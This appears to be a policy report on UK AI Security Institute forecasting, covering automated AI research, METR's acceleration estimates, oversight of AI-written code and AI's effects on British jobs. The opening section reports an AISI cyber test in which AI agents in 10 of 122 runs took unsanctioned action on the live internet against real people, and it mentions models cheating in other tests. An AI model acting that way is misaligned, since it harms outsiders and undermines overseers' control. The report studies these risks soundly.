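In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) got evidence about the other three conditions by accident, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a cyber test. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

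That is 8% of runs. With so few cases, a standard calculation gives a range of about 4% to 14%, which applies only to the same challenge with the same mix of models. AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, to find out what the models could do. An ordinary customer's agent would usually have less freedom, so the 8% is not an estimate for agents in everyday use.

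AISI regained control, containing the activity within roughly an hour of discovering it. The activity was already sustained by then, so that hour doesn't measure how long the agents acted unchecked. The incident also doesn't show that any agent wanted to escape. An agent that attacks outsiders while trying to solve a puzzle may be doing its assigned task by forbidden means, much like the models that cheated in AISI's other tests.

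Autonomous agents were also involved in several widely reported hacking incidents earlier in the year, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted. Sceptics can no longer argue, as they could before 2026, that agents would take serious unauthorised action only in contrived laboratory exercises. It is still unclear how often agents do so in normal use, and whether people would still catch them if the agents were better at hiding.

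### Why automated research dominates the forecast

Most of the trend lines that government teams use come from years in which people did nearly all AI research. If AI systems take over much of that research, progress could speed up, and forecasts based on those trends would then underestimate it. For example, a cyber time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows about sixfold in a year. If research went twice as fast and the doubling time halved, the horizon would grow about 34-fold in a year.

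Faster research would affect all four conditions for losing control. Dangerous abilities would arrive sooner, leaving less time to find out what the systems tend to do. The RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026) points out that AI systems doing research inside a company have insider-level access to its most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the development of future systems. With AI doing more of the work, people would also have less chance of noticing and correcting a mistake.

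The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds the next. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes in its introduction that some economic models predict many years of progress at the current rate compressed into months. It also reports significant disagreement, much of it about whether faster research would keep accelerating further research or the gains would run out.

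### A model of accelerating progress

A simple growth model makes this disagreement precise:

g = k × A^(λ−β)

A is the level of AI technology, g is its rate of progress (proportional growth per year), and k sets the starting speed. The exponent λ measures how much improvements in AI speed up research, so a 1% rise in A speeds up progress by about λ%. The exponent β measures how much harder research becomes as the easier discoveries run out, so the same 1% rise also slows progress by about β%.

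If λ is greater than β, the first effect is stronger and progress accelerates. If β is greater, progress continues but slows down. Each doubling of A multiplies the rate of progress by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. The table uses β = 1 and an assumed first doubling time of one year.

| λ | Each doubling compared with the one before | Length of the fifth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
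|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | About 13% shorter | 7 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | About 23% longer | 28 months | 30 years |

Ten doublings make the technology about a thousand times better in all three rows, but they take anywhere from under six years to thirty. The paths would be hard to tell apart in the first two years, because the second doubling takes about 10 to 15 months depending on the row, a difference that measurement noise could easily hide.

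Researchers don't know λ and β precisely enough to choose a row. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve, which is only one of the inputs, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The exponents could also change. If λ stayed at 1.2, the formula would give infinitely advanced technology in less than eight years. That is impossible, so λ would have to fall or β rise at some point. Forecasters can't use the model to determine whether that would happen before or after AI became dangerous.

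It also describes a world in which AI already does most of the research. Before then, progress can speed up for a different reason, because AI takes over one kind of work after another from slower humans. This speedup would occur even if λ were below β, but it would end once AI had taken over all the work it could.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

The most common objection to runaway progress is that research needs computing power as well as researchers. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A million automated researchers would be of limited use if they had to share the same chips.

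The objection is effectively that λ is lower than it looks. Suppose λ would be 1.2 if compute grew in step with the number of AI researchers, but fixed compute halves the benefit of adding researchers. Then λ is effectively 0.6, and each doubling takes about 32% longer than the last instead of 13% less time. In this example, progress accelerates only if at least 83% of the original benefit remains, so even a mild bottleneck could prevent an explosion.

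One reply is that compute isn't fixed, since the amount used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Another is that AI can reduce the compute that experiments need, for example by writing code that uses the chips more efficiently or by choosing better experiments. The first reply is weaker, because compute was also growing quickly before AI did much research, and progress will accelerate only if something improves faster than it did then. More efficient experiments could be that improvement, unless the important discoveries turn out to require experiments on nearly full-sized models, which need a lot of compute however well AI designs them.

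### What AISI told the Prime Minister

The clearest official use of these ideas is the four-page letter that AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. Burnham responded by putting AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda. According to Inc. Russia, the directors drew on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations.

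Their argument has several steps. AI already does a large part of AI research, which could speed up progress substantially as early as 2027. People may become unable to check all the work, and governments may learn about the most capable systems late because companies use them in secret first. Existing safety methods may not be enough for much stronger systems. They concluded that AI could outpace human oversight, and Burnham read this conclusion to Parliament. Some of the steps have better evidence than others.

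### How much of the research AI does

The directors gave figures from two companies. At Anthropic, Claude models led 26% of research work under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI contributed substantially to more than 90% of the work. At OpenAI, the average researcher managed agents that did nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. At OpenAI's public prices, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

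Sarma and colleagues agree that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, and several leading companies have said publicly that AI writes most of their new code. But Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. The directors also wrote that Anthropic had not yet recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.

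This first step is well supported as long as the figures aren't taken as measures of progress. The OpenAI numbers describe how much work agents do and what it would cost, and a company can spend a lot on agents that get little done. OpenAI's agents still failed on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they attempted in October. In September, OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same publication, it cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of agent use. People still set the company's priorities and judged which results to pursue.

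### Whether progress has sped up

In October, Sarma and colleagues thought it was unclear how much AI was accelerating research, since the companies don't report this systematically. A few weeks later, METR published the most detailed outside study of the question, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

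METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR measured the pace with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A value of 1 in the table means the earlier pace.

| Estimate | Pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
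| Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| METR, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

All these estimates are above 1, so some acceleration is likely, but its size is much less certain. The fall to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index mostly covers work that is easy to check.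 Both would make the speed-up look larger than it is. Ho and colleagues also found in simulations that their method often detected acceleration when progress was steady.

According to the commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A result that goes against the researchers' own expectations deserves somewhat more trust.

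METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that training compute hadn't grown faster than before, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would have gone about 1.2 times as fast as before.

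Anthropic employees who used the best internal model gave a much higher estimate in informal polls, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. The two figures may conflict less than they seem to. If AI made 55% of the company's work 12 times as fast and didn't change the rest, the company would be only about twice as fast overall. The other 45% might include waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to try next.

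Sceptics can also point out that the rate of progress of publicly released models hasn't clearly changed. Zvi acknowledges that someone who looked only at those models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. Naam's analysis of OpenAI's workplace data also found that reliable performance on real research tasks had improved slowly. METR's answer depends on models that outsiders can't test, so the sceptics' position was reasonable on the evidence they had. It is weaker now, though one index at one company isn't enough to refute it.

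### Acceleration in 2027

The directors wrote that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times. This will lead to a further speed-up in 2027 only if recent trends continue, and there is much less evidence that they will.

The simplest forecast extrapolates the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, used the company's data to project that Claude would lead its research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on the curve. If the share rose from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August and keeps rising in a straight line, it reaches 90% in late November 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches 90% around the end of January 2027, about ten months sooner. Both curves assume that the remaining work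 is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over, which is doubtful because companies automate the easiest tasks first. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

METR's result doesn't settle whether λ exceeds β either. In the growth model with λ at 1.2, the rate of progress doubles only after A has grown 32-fold. If A stands for the efficiency of algorithms and improves three- to tenfold a year, that doubling takes one and a half to three years. Anthropic's pace seems to have doubled in about a year. A more natural explanation is that AI took over new kinds of research work during the year, which could have happened even if λ is below β. If it is, the pace might rise further as AI takes on more work and then level off or decline.

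METR found no significant limit in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop progress in the next 12 months. This counts against the strongest form of the compute objection, that AI can't speed up research at all without more chips. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it said it wasn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the public version. The finding also doesn't imply that progress will speed up, since it could continue at its present rate.

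The directors were therefore justified in saying that AI could speed up progress substantially in 2027. The evidence would not have justified saying that it will, and even whether it is likely is open to dispute.

### Whether people can check the work

The next step in the directors' argument doesn't require full automation. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand some of the checking to other AI systems, and undetected mistakes may affect the next generation of models.

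Suppose a research group makes 100 code changes a week, one change in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, and human reviewers catch 90% of the flaws in the changes they read. They would miss about one flaw every two years. If AI raises the number of changes to 1,000 a week but the reviewers can still read only 100, nearly one flaw a week would be missed, 91 times as many as before. If an AI reviewer reads the other 900 changes and catches 80% of their flaws, the number missed would fall to 19 times the original. If the AI reviewer has the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code and catches only 20%, the number would be 73 times the original.

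The danger depends on how good the AI reviewers are and on whether their errors are independent of the writers' errors. A company could test both by planting flaws. It could also slow changes to a pace its reviewers can handle, but it would lose some of the speed it wanted from automation.

The directors wrote of safety methods in general that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". This is true, and AISI's own work supports it. The institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, and it considers making AI always follow its users' instructions an unsolved problem. But the statement is weaker than it may sound, because nobody can test a safety method on a system that doesn't exist yet, so reliable evidence would be missing whether or not the method will work. The lack of evidence becomes alarming mainly when progress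 is rapid, because developers may then build the stronger systems before anyone has had time to do the tests.

AI might also speed up safety research. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for automating research, since an automated researcher could work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. If AI doubled the pace of both kinds of research, safety research would fall no further behind, but people would have half as long to make decisions. However, AI may help less with safety. METR's staff found that AI did poorly at designing useful new tests of AI models and at other tasks that call for judgement, which make up much of safety research. This limited evidence supports the directors' view that oversight could fall behind.

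People at the companies can still intervene. On the day the letter came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. At twice the old pace, six weeks of progress equals about three months at the earlier rate. One company's voluntary delay is some evidence that correction is possible, but it doesn't show whether companies would accept a much longer delay while their competitors carried on.

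### What outsiders can't see

The directors also warned that companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. METR's figure of 1.9 is strong evidence for this, because it depends on internal models that finished training between July and October 2026, none of which was public when METR reported. An outside forecaster who used only released models would have underestimated Anthropic's progress.

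In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small. METR also thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. METR later said the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

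Even METR's assessment is hard for others to check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the full report. White wrote that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify.

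Both reasons are plausible, and if the details would speed up competitors, publishing them could make the danger worse. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in how the findings looked, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement of the evidence behind its own conclusion. A government body with security clearance could read the full version without publishing it, which would give ministers a second opinion with little risk to the company's secrets.

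### What the directors were unsure of

The directors called themselves "highly uncertain" because they didn't know when progress would speed up or by how much. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow it down, and so could AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. They also pointed out that much of their data came from the developers' own assessments.

AI's difficulty with ambiguous results may be the most important of these limits, because research often produces them. Two days after the date of the letter, AISI announced that the two OpenAI models in its network test had "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research", which the institute hadn't seen before. This suggests that lack of original insight is becoming less of an obstacle. The test is less relevant to ambiguity, because a successful break-in is obvious straight away. A researcher training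 a new kind of model may have to decide whether a small improvement is real, whether it will last at a larger scale, and whether it is worth a month of the company's computing power.

The directors' conclusion could be right even if AI never becomes good at such decisions and λ stays below β, as long as capabilities grow faster than oversight for long enough to matter. A one-off doubling of the pace might be enough. The conclusion could also be wrong despite rapid acceleration, if AI improves oversight just as quickly. Officials therefore need to track both capabilities and oversight. Most published measures, such as how much code AI writes or how fast test scores rise, cover only capabilities. To track oversight, AISI could ask companies what share of AI-written changes a person reads, how many planted flaws reviewers catch, and how long it takes to stop an agent after its first unauthorised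 action.

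## Effects on jobs and productivity

AI companies handed much of their own research to AI agents within a year. If other employers moved as fast, many people could lose work before ministers had decided how to help them. The AI Security Institute lists "threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market" among the large-scale risks it wants to model, along with risks to critical infrastructure. The institute's *Navigating the uncharted* explains that the greatest risks from new technologies usually come from how people deploy and adopt them, rather than from the technology itself.

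A shock to jobs would also hit the public finances. Finance and related professional services, which are highly exposed to AI, generated £110.2 billion in tax in 2024, or 12.3% of all receipts, according to City AM's *Britain’s most AI-exposed sectors foot biggest tax bill*. If that revenue fell by a tenth, the government would lose £11 billion a year just as more people claimed benefits.

Some economists want governments to prepare before the evidence is clear. CNA's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* reports a joint statement from July 2026 that called for new policies and institutions. Anton Korinek, an organiser of the statement who also works for Anthropic, said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late." He said societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

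### From exposure to displacement

Forecasts about jobs often go wrong by confusing four different things. Exposure is the extent to which AI could do or help with an occupation's tasks. Adoption is the actual use of AI at work. A productivity gain is more or better output per hour of work. Displacement happens when people lose work, or don't get it, because AI does it instead.

The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (January 2026) cites an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that about 70% of British workers are in occupations exposed to AI, compared with about 60% in the United States. For about half of the exposed British workers, the IMF expects AI to be more of a help than a replacement, partly because society may not want AI to make certain decisions unsupervised. The government warns that researchers have done little to check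 such estimates against what later happened to jobs.

A job can be exposed to AI without the employer adopting it. For example, a law firm may ban a tool that could draft its contracts. Firms that do adopt AI may not become more productive, because staff may spend the time they save on correcting mistakes. And a firm that becomes more productive may use the gain to serve more customers instead of cutting jobs.

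Workers can also lose their jobs to AI that their employer hasn't adopted. Polish Express' *Bezprecedensowa utrata miejsc pracy z powodu AI. Jaki będzie plan awaryjny?* reports that the publisher Reach planned to cut 220 newsroom jobs because fewer readers were arriving from search engines, partly because AI now answers their questions directly. Other workers keep their jobs but earn less. In *'My job is going'* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News, British translators said that clients now paid them reduced rates to correct machine translations, even when they had to redo the whole text.

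Headlines often skip the steps between AI affecting tasks and workers losing jobs. In 2024 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, estimated that existing AI could affect 11% of tasks, rising to 59% if companies integrated it more deeply. IPPR's press release, *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI*, led with the worst of several scenarios, although others included large gains in wages and output. Polish Express later reported the 11% as the share of British jobs at high risk of replacement, although a worker who loses some tasks still has the rest to do.

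### A worked estimate

Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people. AI could help with tasks that take up 40% of their time, workers use it for 25% of that time, and it halves the time those tasks take. The saving is:

0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.05

The same output now needs 5% fewer hours, or 950 people if everyone works the same hours as before. But if lower prices or better service raise demand, employers need more hours again. Employment returns to 1,000 when output grows by about 5.3%, because 1/0.95 is about 1.053. The table also covers 75% adoption, which cuts the hours needed by 15%.

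| Growth in demand for the output | Jobs at 25% adoption | Jobs at 75% adoption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 850 |
| 5% | 998 | 893 |
| 10% | 1,045 | 935 |
| 20% | 1,140 | 1,020 |

If demand grows by 10%, employment rises in one column and falls in the other. An analyst who knows only that 40% of an occupation's tasks are exposed can't tell whether the occupation will grow or shrink.

Whether demand grows enough to restore employment depends partly on prices. If wages are a firm's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, prices fall by 5%, and employment recovers if each 1% price cut attracts about 1% more business. If wages are 60% of costs, prices fall by only 3%, and each 1% cut has to attract about 1.7% more business. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, told AFP that cheaper products could increase employment this way, though he expected a painful transition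 because new jobs take time to appear.

In June 2026 the Treasury and DSIT set up the AI Economics Institute to improve estimates of AI's effects on jobs and productivity. Its prospectus (AI Economics Institute, 2026) says existing models rely on untested assumptions about adoption, how easily AI replaces labour, how workers move between jobs, and how demand responds.

Adoption is the easiest of these to observe, and it has been low. The UK government reported that about one in five firms used AI or planned to, and that under a third of employees in adopting firms used it. If all firms were the same size, fewer than 7% of employees would be using AI, and the saving in the example would be under 1.4% even if they used it for every exposed task. The true share is probably higher, because large firms adopt more often. In the United States, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in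 eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months held, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would more than triple in eight months. A jobs forecast based only on the pace of capability would therefore predict change much too soon.

### AISI's productivity pilot

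AISI has tried to measure the third number in the estimate, the time saved. In February 2026 it published a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit, which has since become part of the AI Economics Institute. AISI's *AI and the future of work* describes a randomised controlled trial with 500 people, recruited through the online platform Prolific and intended to represent the British workforce. Some had access to a leading language model from early 2025, while the control group had no AI.

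The researchers started from O*NET, an American database that breaks occupations into tasks and activities. They chose the most widespread activity in each of its four categories and designed a task for each that required no specialist knowledge. AI graders scored the answers, and people checked a sample. The study measured the quality of the answers, the time taken, and points per minute, which is the quality score divided by the time.

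| Activity | Quality | Time | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes, materials or surroundings | +22% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Drafting and specifying technical equipment | +23% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Organising, planning and prioritising work | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Interpreting information for others | No significant change | −42% | +102% |
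| Average of the four | +25% | No significant change | +61% |

On the first two tasks, people with AI produced better work without clearly saving time, so an employer would get better monitoring or drafting but might still need as many hours of work. Only the fourth task showed time savings that could let an employer produce the same output with fewer workers.

"No significant change" means that the study couldn't distinguish the effect from chance, not that there was no effect. Quality rose by 25% and points per minute by 61%, so people with AI took about 22% less time on average. Using 22% instead of 50% in the worked estimate lowers the saving in hours from 5% to 2.2%.

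The pilot also can't establish that AI is worse at helping people plan. AISI suggests that AI gave no measurable help on the planning task because the task asked for open-ended strategic proposals, which models handle less well. But the average quality gain across the four tasks was higher than the gains on the first two, and the results for the fourth imply a gain of only about 17%. So if all four tasks counted equally, the estimate for planning would have been nearly 40%, though too imprecise to count as evidence. Human and AI graders also agreed least on this task.

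AISI calls its results preliminary, and if each participant did one task, each group had only about 60 people per task. Points per minute can also mislead, because it counts 10 points in five minutes the same as 20 points in ten, while a hospital manager would rather have one complete rota than two half-finished ones.

All 412 British occupational groups include the four activities tested, but AISI says it can't tell whether gains on separate tasks would make a whole occupation much more productive. It plans to test more activities and to give the same tasks to AI agents with minimal human input. Forecasters would learn more about job displacement from the agent experiment, since the pilot measured only how much AI helps a person who is still doing the work.

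### Faster work, but not always more output

Other experiments also found that AI speeds up individual tasks. The UK government's review lists speed gains ranging from 20% for some IT support to 59% for writing, all measured before today's agents were available. *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes one exception, an experiment in which tasks took developers 20% longer with AI.

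Even when people save time, an organisation may not produce more. An official British evaluation of Microsoft's M365 Copilot found small time savings on most uses, especially writing, but no evidence that they improved productivity. Staff did some extra work only because they had the tool, according to the evaluation summary reposted by jsr6720 in *major M365 pilot shows small modest AI improvements*. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, quotes a study of 200 employees at an American technology company who ran several AI agents at once and revived tasks they had long put off. The employees didn't have less to do, though their employer may have benefited.

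The clearest case is software, where Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). If both figures apply to the same developers, each release now involves more than twice as much coding activity. Some of that activity may improve quality, which a count of releases would miss. But a forecaster who measured productivity by coding activity would greatly overstate how much more software people were getting.

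National statistics haven't settled the question either. Sharma reports in *AI is boosting UK productivity, but it's coming at a cost* that economists at the London School of Economics estimated that British productivity grew by 1.6% a year between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.3% over the previous decade, and thought AI was probably the reason. They used tax records, which suggest that the number of people in work fell by 133,000, whereas official statistics show it rising by 377,000. The difference of 510,000 is about 1.5% of the workforce. Spread over six quarters, it accounts for about one percentage point of annual productivity growth, so using the official job figures would reduce growth to roughly 0.6% a year and remove most of the apparent acceleration.

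### What has happened to employment

Studies of AI's effect on jobs reach different results partly because they compare different people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, at Stanford University, used American payroll records to compare young workers in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. Klein Teeselink counted British job adverts, and Left Foot Forward, a political news site, cites research from King's College London on employers with highly exposed staff. The UK government's assessment also covers the Yale Budget Lab's study of the mix of American occupations and a Danish study of workers and workplaces that had adopted AI. Macquarie University and three central banks, including the Bank of England, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives (AI News, 2026). Wu examined graduate unemployment.

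| Evidence | Finding | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| American payrolls, August 2026 | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs is 19% below that of their peers | Whether their employers use AI |
| British job adverts | 3.9% fewer for each standard deviation of extra exposure, with adverts back at their original level after about 20 months | Jobs that employers fill without advertising |
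| British employers with highly exposed staff | Employment fell 4.5% from 2021 to 2025, almost all in routine entry-level jobs | Causes that predate ChatGPT |
| Mix of American occupations | Changing no faster than in earlier technological shifts | Changes within one age group |
| Danish workers and workplaces | No measurable effect on earnings or hours | Effects of newer AI |
| Executives in four countries | Over 90% of firms report no measurable change in staff numbers from AI in three years | Vacancies that firms quietly left unfilled |
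| Wu's analysis | No spike in graduate unemployment | Graduates who settled for other work |

The most striking result is Stanford's 19% gap in young workers' employment between exposed and unexposed occupations. The gap has grown since the 2025 version of the study, which reported a 13% fall in employment. A gap like this can arise without any unemployment, because workers can move between occupations. If exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people and 10 move from the first to the second, employment becomes 90 in one and 110 in the other, a gap of 18%. The Stanford payroll result is therefore compatible with Wu's, and the title of the August update begins "No Widespread Displacement".

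Youth employment can also fall sharply while national employment figures change little. If the 1,000-person occupation in the worked estimate includes 100 people under 25 and loses 50 jobs, all because it hires fewer people in that age group, youth employment halves while total employment falls by 5%. A study of whole occupations could easily miss the drop among young workers.

Asking people directly hasn't produced a clear answer. Eastern Eye's *One in 25 UK workers* reported that 4% of British workers in a survey for IPPR said they had lost a job because of AI. Applied to everyone in work, that would be about 1.4 million people, which is hard to reconcile with so few firms reporting any effect on staff numbers. Workers can't always know why they lost a job, and some may have meant a lost freelance contract. Employers, on the other hand, may understate the effect. Kanishka Narayan, the British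 AI minister, warned that official data could miss part of it because firms adopt AI without linking it to their staffing decisions, Polish Express reported.

Exposed jobs also differ from other jobs in ways unrelated to AI. Interest rates began to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and hit finance, information and professional services especially hard. The Yale researchers think this may explain falling recruitment better than AI does. Remote work is another possible explanation, since people can do many exposed jobs from home, and employers may prefer experienced staff if new recruits are harder to train at a distance. In Britain, a higher minimum wage has also discouraged hiring. Hospitality, which has little exposure to AI, accounted for 53% of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025.

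### Separating AI from the hiring cycle

To isolate AI's effect, researchers need to compare workers who faced the same interest rates and hiring conditions but differed in whether their employers used AI. In this invented example, researchers know which firms adopted AI and measure how youth employment changed in jobs exposed to AI and in other jobs.

| Firms | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
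| Adopted AI | −15% | −6% | 9 points |
| Didn't adopt AI | −10% | −5% | 5 points |

The 5-point gap at firms without AI must have other causes, such as interest rates. Subtracting it from the 9-point gap at firms with AI leaves 4 points for AI. Researchers who knew only which jobs were exposed would see an average gap of 7 points across the two kinds of firm, and might attribute all of it to AI. Researchers making the comparison should also check that both kinds of firm had the same gap before AI was adopted. To test the remote-work explanation, they could repeat the comparison among exposed jobs that people do on site.

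This design still fails if firms adopt AI because they already plan to cut jobs. According to Geo News, Morgan Stanley found that staff numbers at British firms using AI fell by 8% over the twelve months to October 2025, while American adopters took on more people. The same technology could have had opposite effects in the two countries, or struggling British firms may have adopted it to save money.

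Randomising the date of adoption would help isolate AI's effects on jobs and productivity. A government could give an AI system to 100 randomly chosen offices in January and to another 100 a year later, then compare their hiring, hours and completed work. Both groups would face the same economy, and neither would have chosen its date. The offices would need to control their own recruitment for the trial to detect any effect on jobs.

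A trial within organisations can't measure the effects of competition between them. If firms with AI take customers from firms without it, employment might rise by 2% at the firms with AI and fall by 6% at the others. Comparing the two groups would then make AI look good for jobs even though total employment had fallen. Researchers therefore also need to compare whole industries or regions where AI spread at different speeds.

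Britain is starting to collect the data this would require. More than 20 companies have agreed to tell the AI Economics Institute how they use AI at work, and the institute is exploring access to tax records with the revenue service. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have promised to share insights into how people use their products. Companies that volunteer may be unusually successful or considerate employers, so the institute will also need comparable records from companies that didn't volunteer. In November ministers told MPs that the institute would get an extra £23 million, according to UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026).

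### Official forecasts and plans for a shock

Official forecasters expect gradual change. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the forecasts for the British budget, expects AI to add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the medium term, according to Head Topics' *UK AI Economics Institute Links Corporate Data with Tax Records*. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates 0.4 to 1.2 points a year for Britain over the next decade. After ten years, productivity would be about 2% higher than without AI at the OBR's rate, and 4% to 13% higher at the OECD's.

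The OBR also expects unemployment to peak at 5.1% in the second quarter of 2027 and later fall to 4.1%, while employment grows from 34.4 million in 2026 to 35.4 million in 2031, according to FE News' *Budget 2026* (2026). Narayan has made a contingency plan for "unprecedented" job losses his main priority, though he sees no cause for alarm now. These positions are consistent because a contingency plan covers outcomes worse than the one officials forecast as most likely.

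The speed of change matters as much as its size. If the economy needed 5% fewer hours, as in the worked estimate, and demand didn't grow, Britain would lose about 1.7 million jobs. If that happened within a year, unemployment would rise from 4.9%, its level in mid-2026, to nearly 10%. Spread over ten years, the losses would be about 170,000 jobs a year, fewer than the 200,000 that the OBR expects the economy to add annually.

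In the British scenarios for 2030, job losses depend on how widely AI is adopted as well as how capable it is. AI progress slows in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but the Government Office for Science assumes wider adoption and greater job losses in Open Frontier. The government expects the potential impact on cognitive labour to be "significant" but adoption to vary, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*.

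In January the UK government proposed monitoring six groups of measures: AI capability, its spread through business and society, changes to existing jobs, effects on different groups of people, the wider economy, and new kinds of work. These are still metrics rather than indicators, because the government hasn't specified what levels would prompt a response or what the response would be. It could decide, for example, that the Treasury would release money for retraining if youth employment in jobs exposed to AI fell 5 points further at firms using AI than at similar firms without it for two consecutive quarters.

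## Staff, access and the route from findings to policy

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can't change the law or order a department to repair its computers, so its forecasts matter only if ministers understand and act on them. Its Strategic Awareness team hires some people to produce findings and others to make sure decision makers read them.

### Who does the work

The AI Security Institute looks for researchers with a "T-shaped" profile, meaning broad knowledge of frontier AI and AI safety plus deep expertise in one topic, such as computing power or the labour market, or one method, such as forecasting or quantitative modelling. It also lists skills in statistics, survey work, expert interviews, building dashboards and explaining technical ideas to non-technical audiences, though candidates do not need all of them. It prefers people who want to affect policy over those drawn to new ideas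 of mainly academic interest.

Researchers need broad knowledge because ministers' questions seldom stay within one specialism. To estimate when a freely downloadable model will match the best closed one at cyberattacks, a researcher has to know about test results, chips and Chinese developers. Researchers also need deep knowledge to avoid plausible mistakes. A generalist could easily read AISI's two doubling times for cyber tasks as an acceleration, although they cover different periods.

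| Role | Main work | What AISI looks for | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
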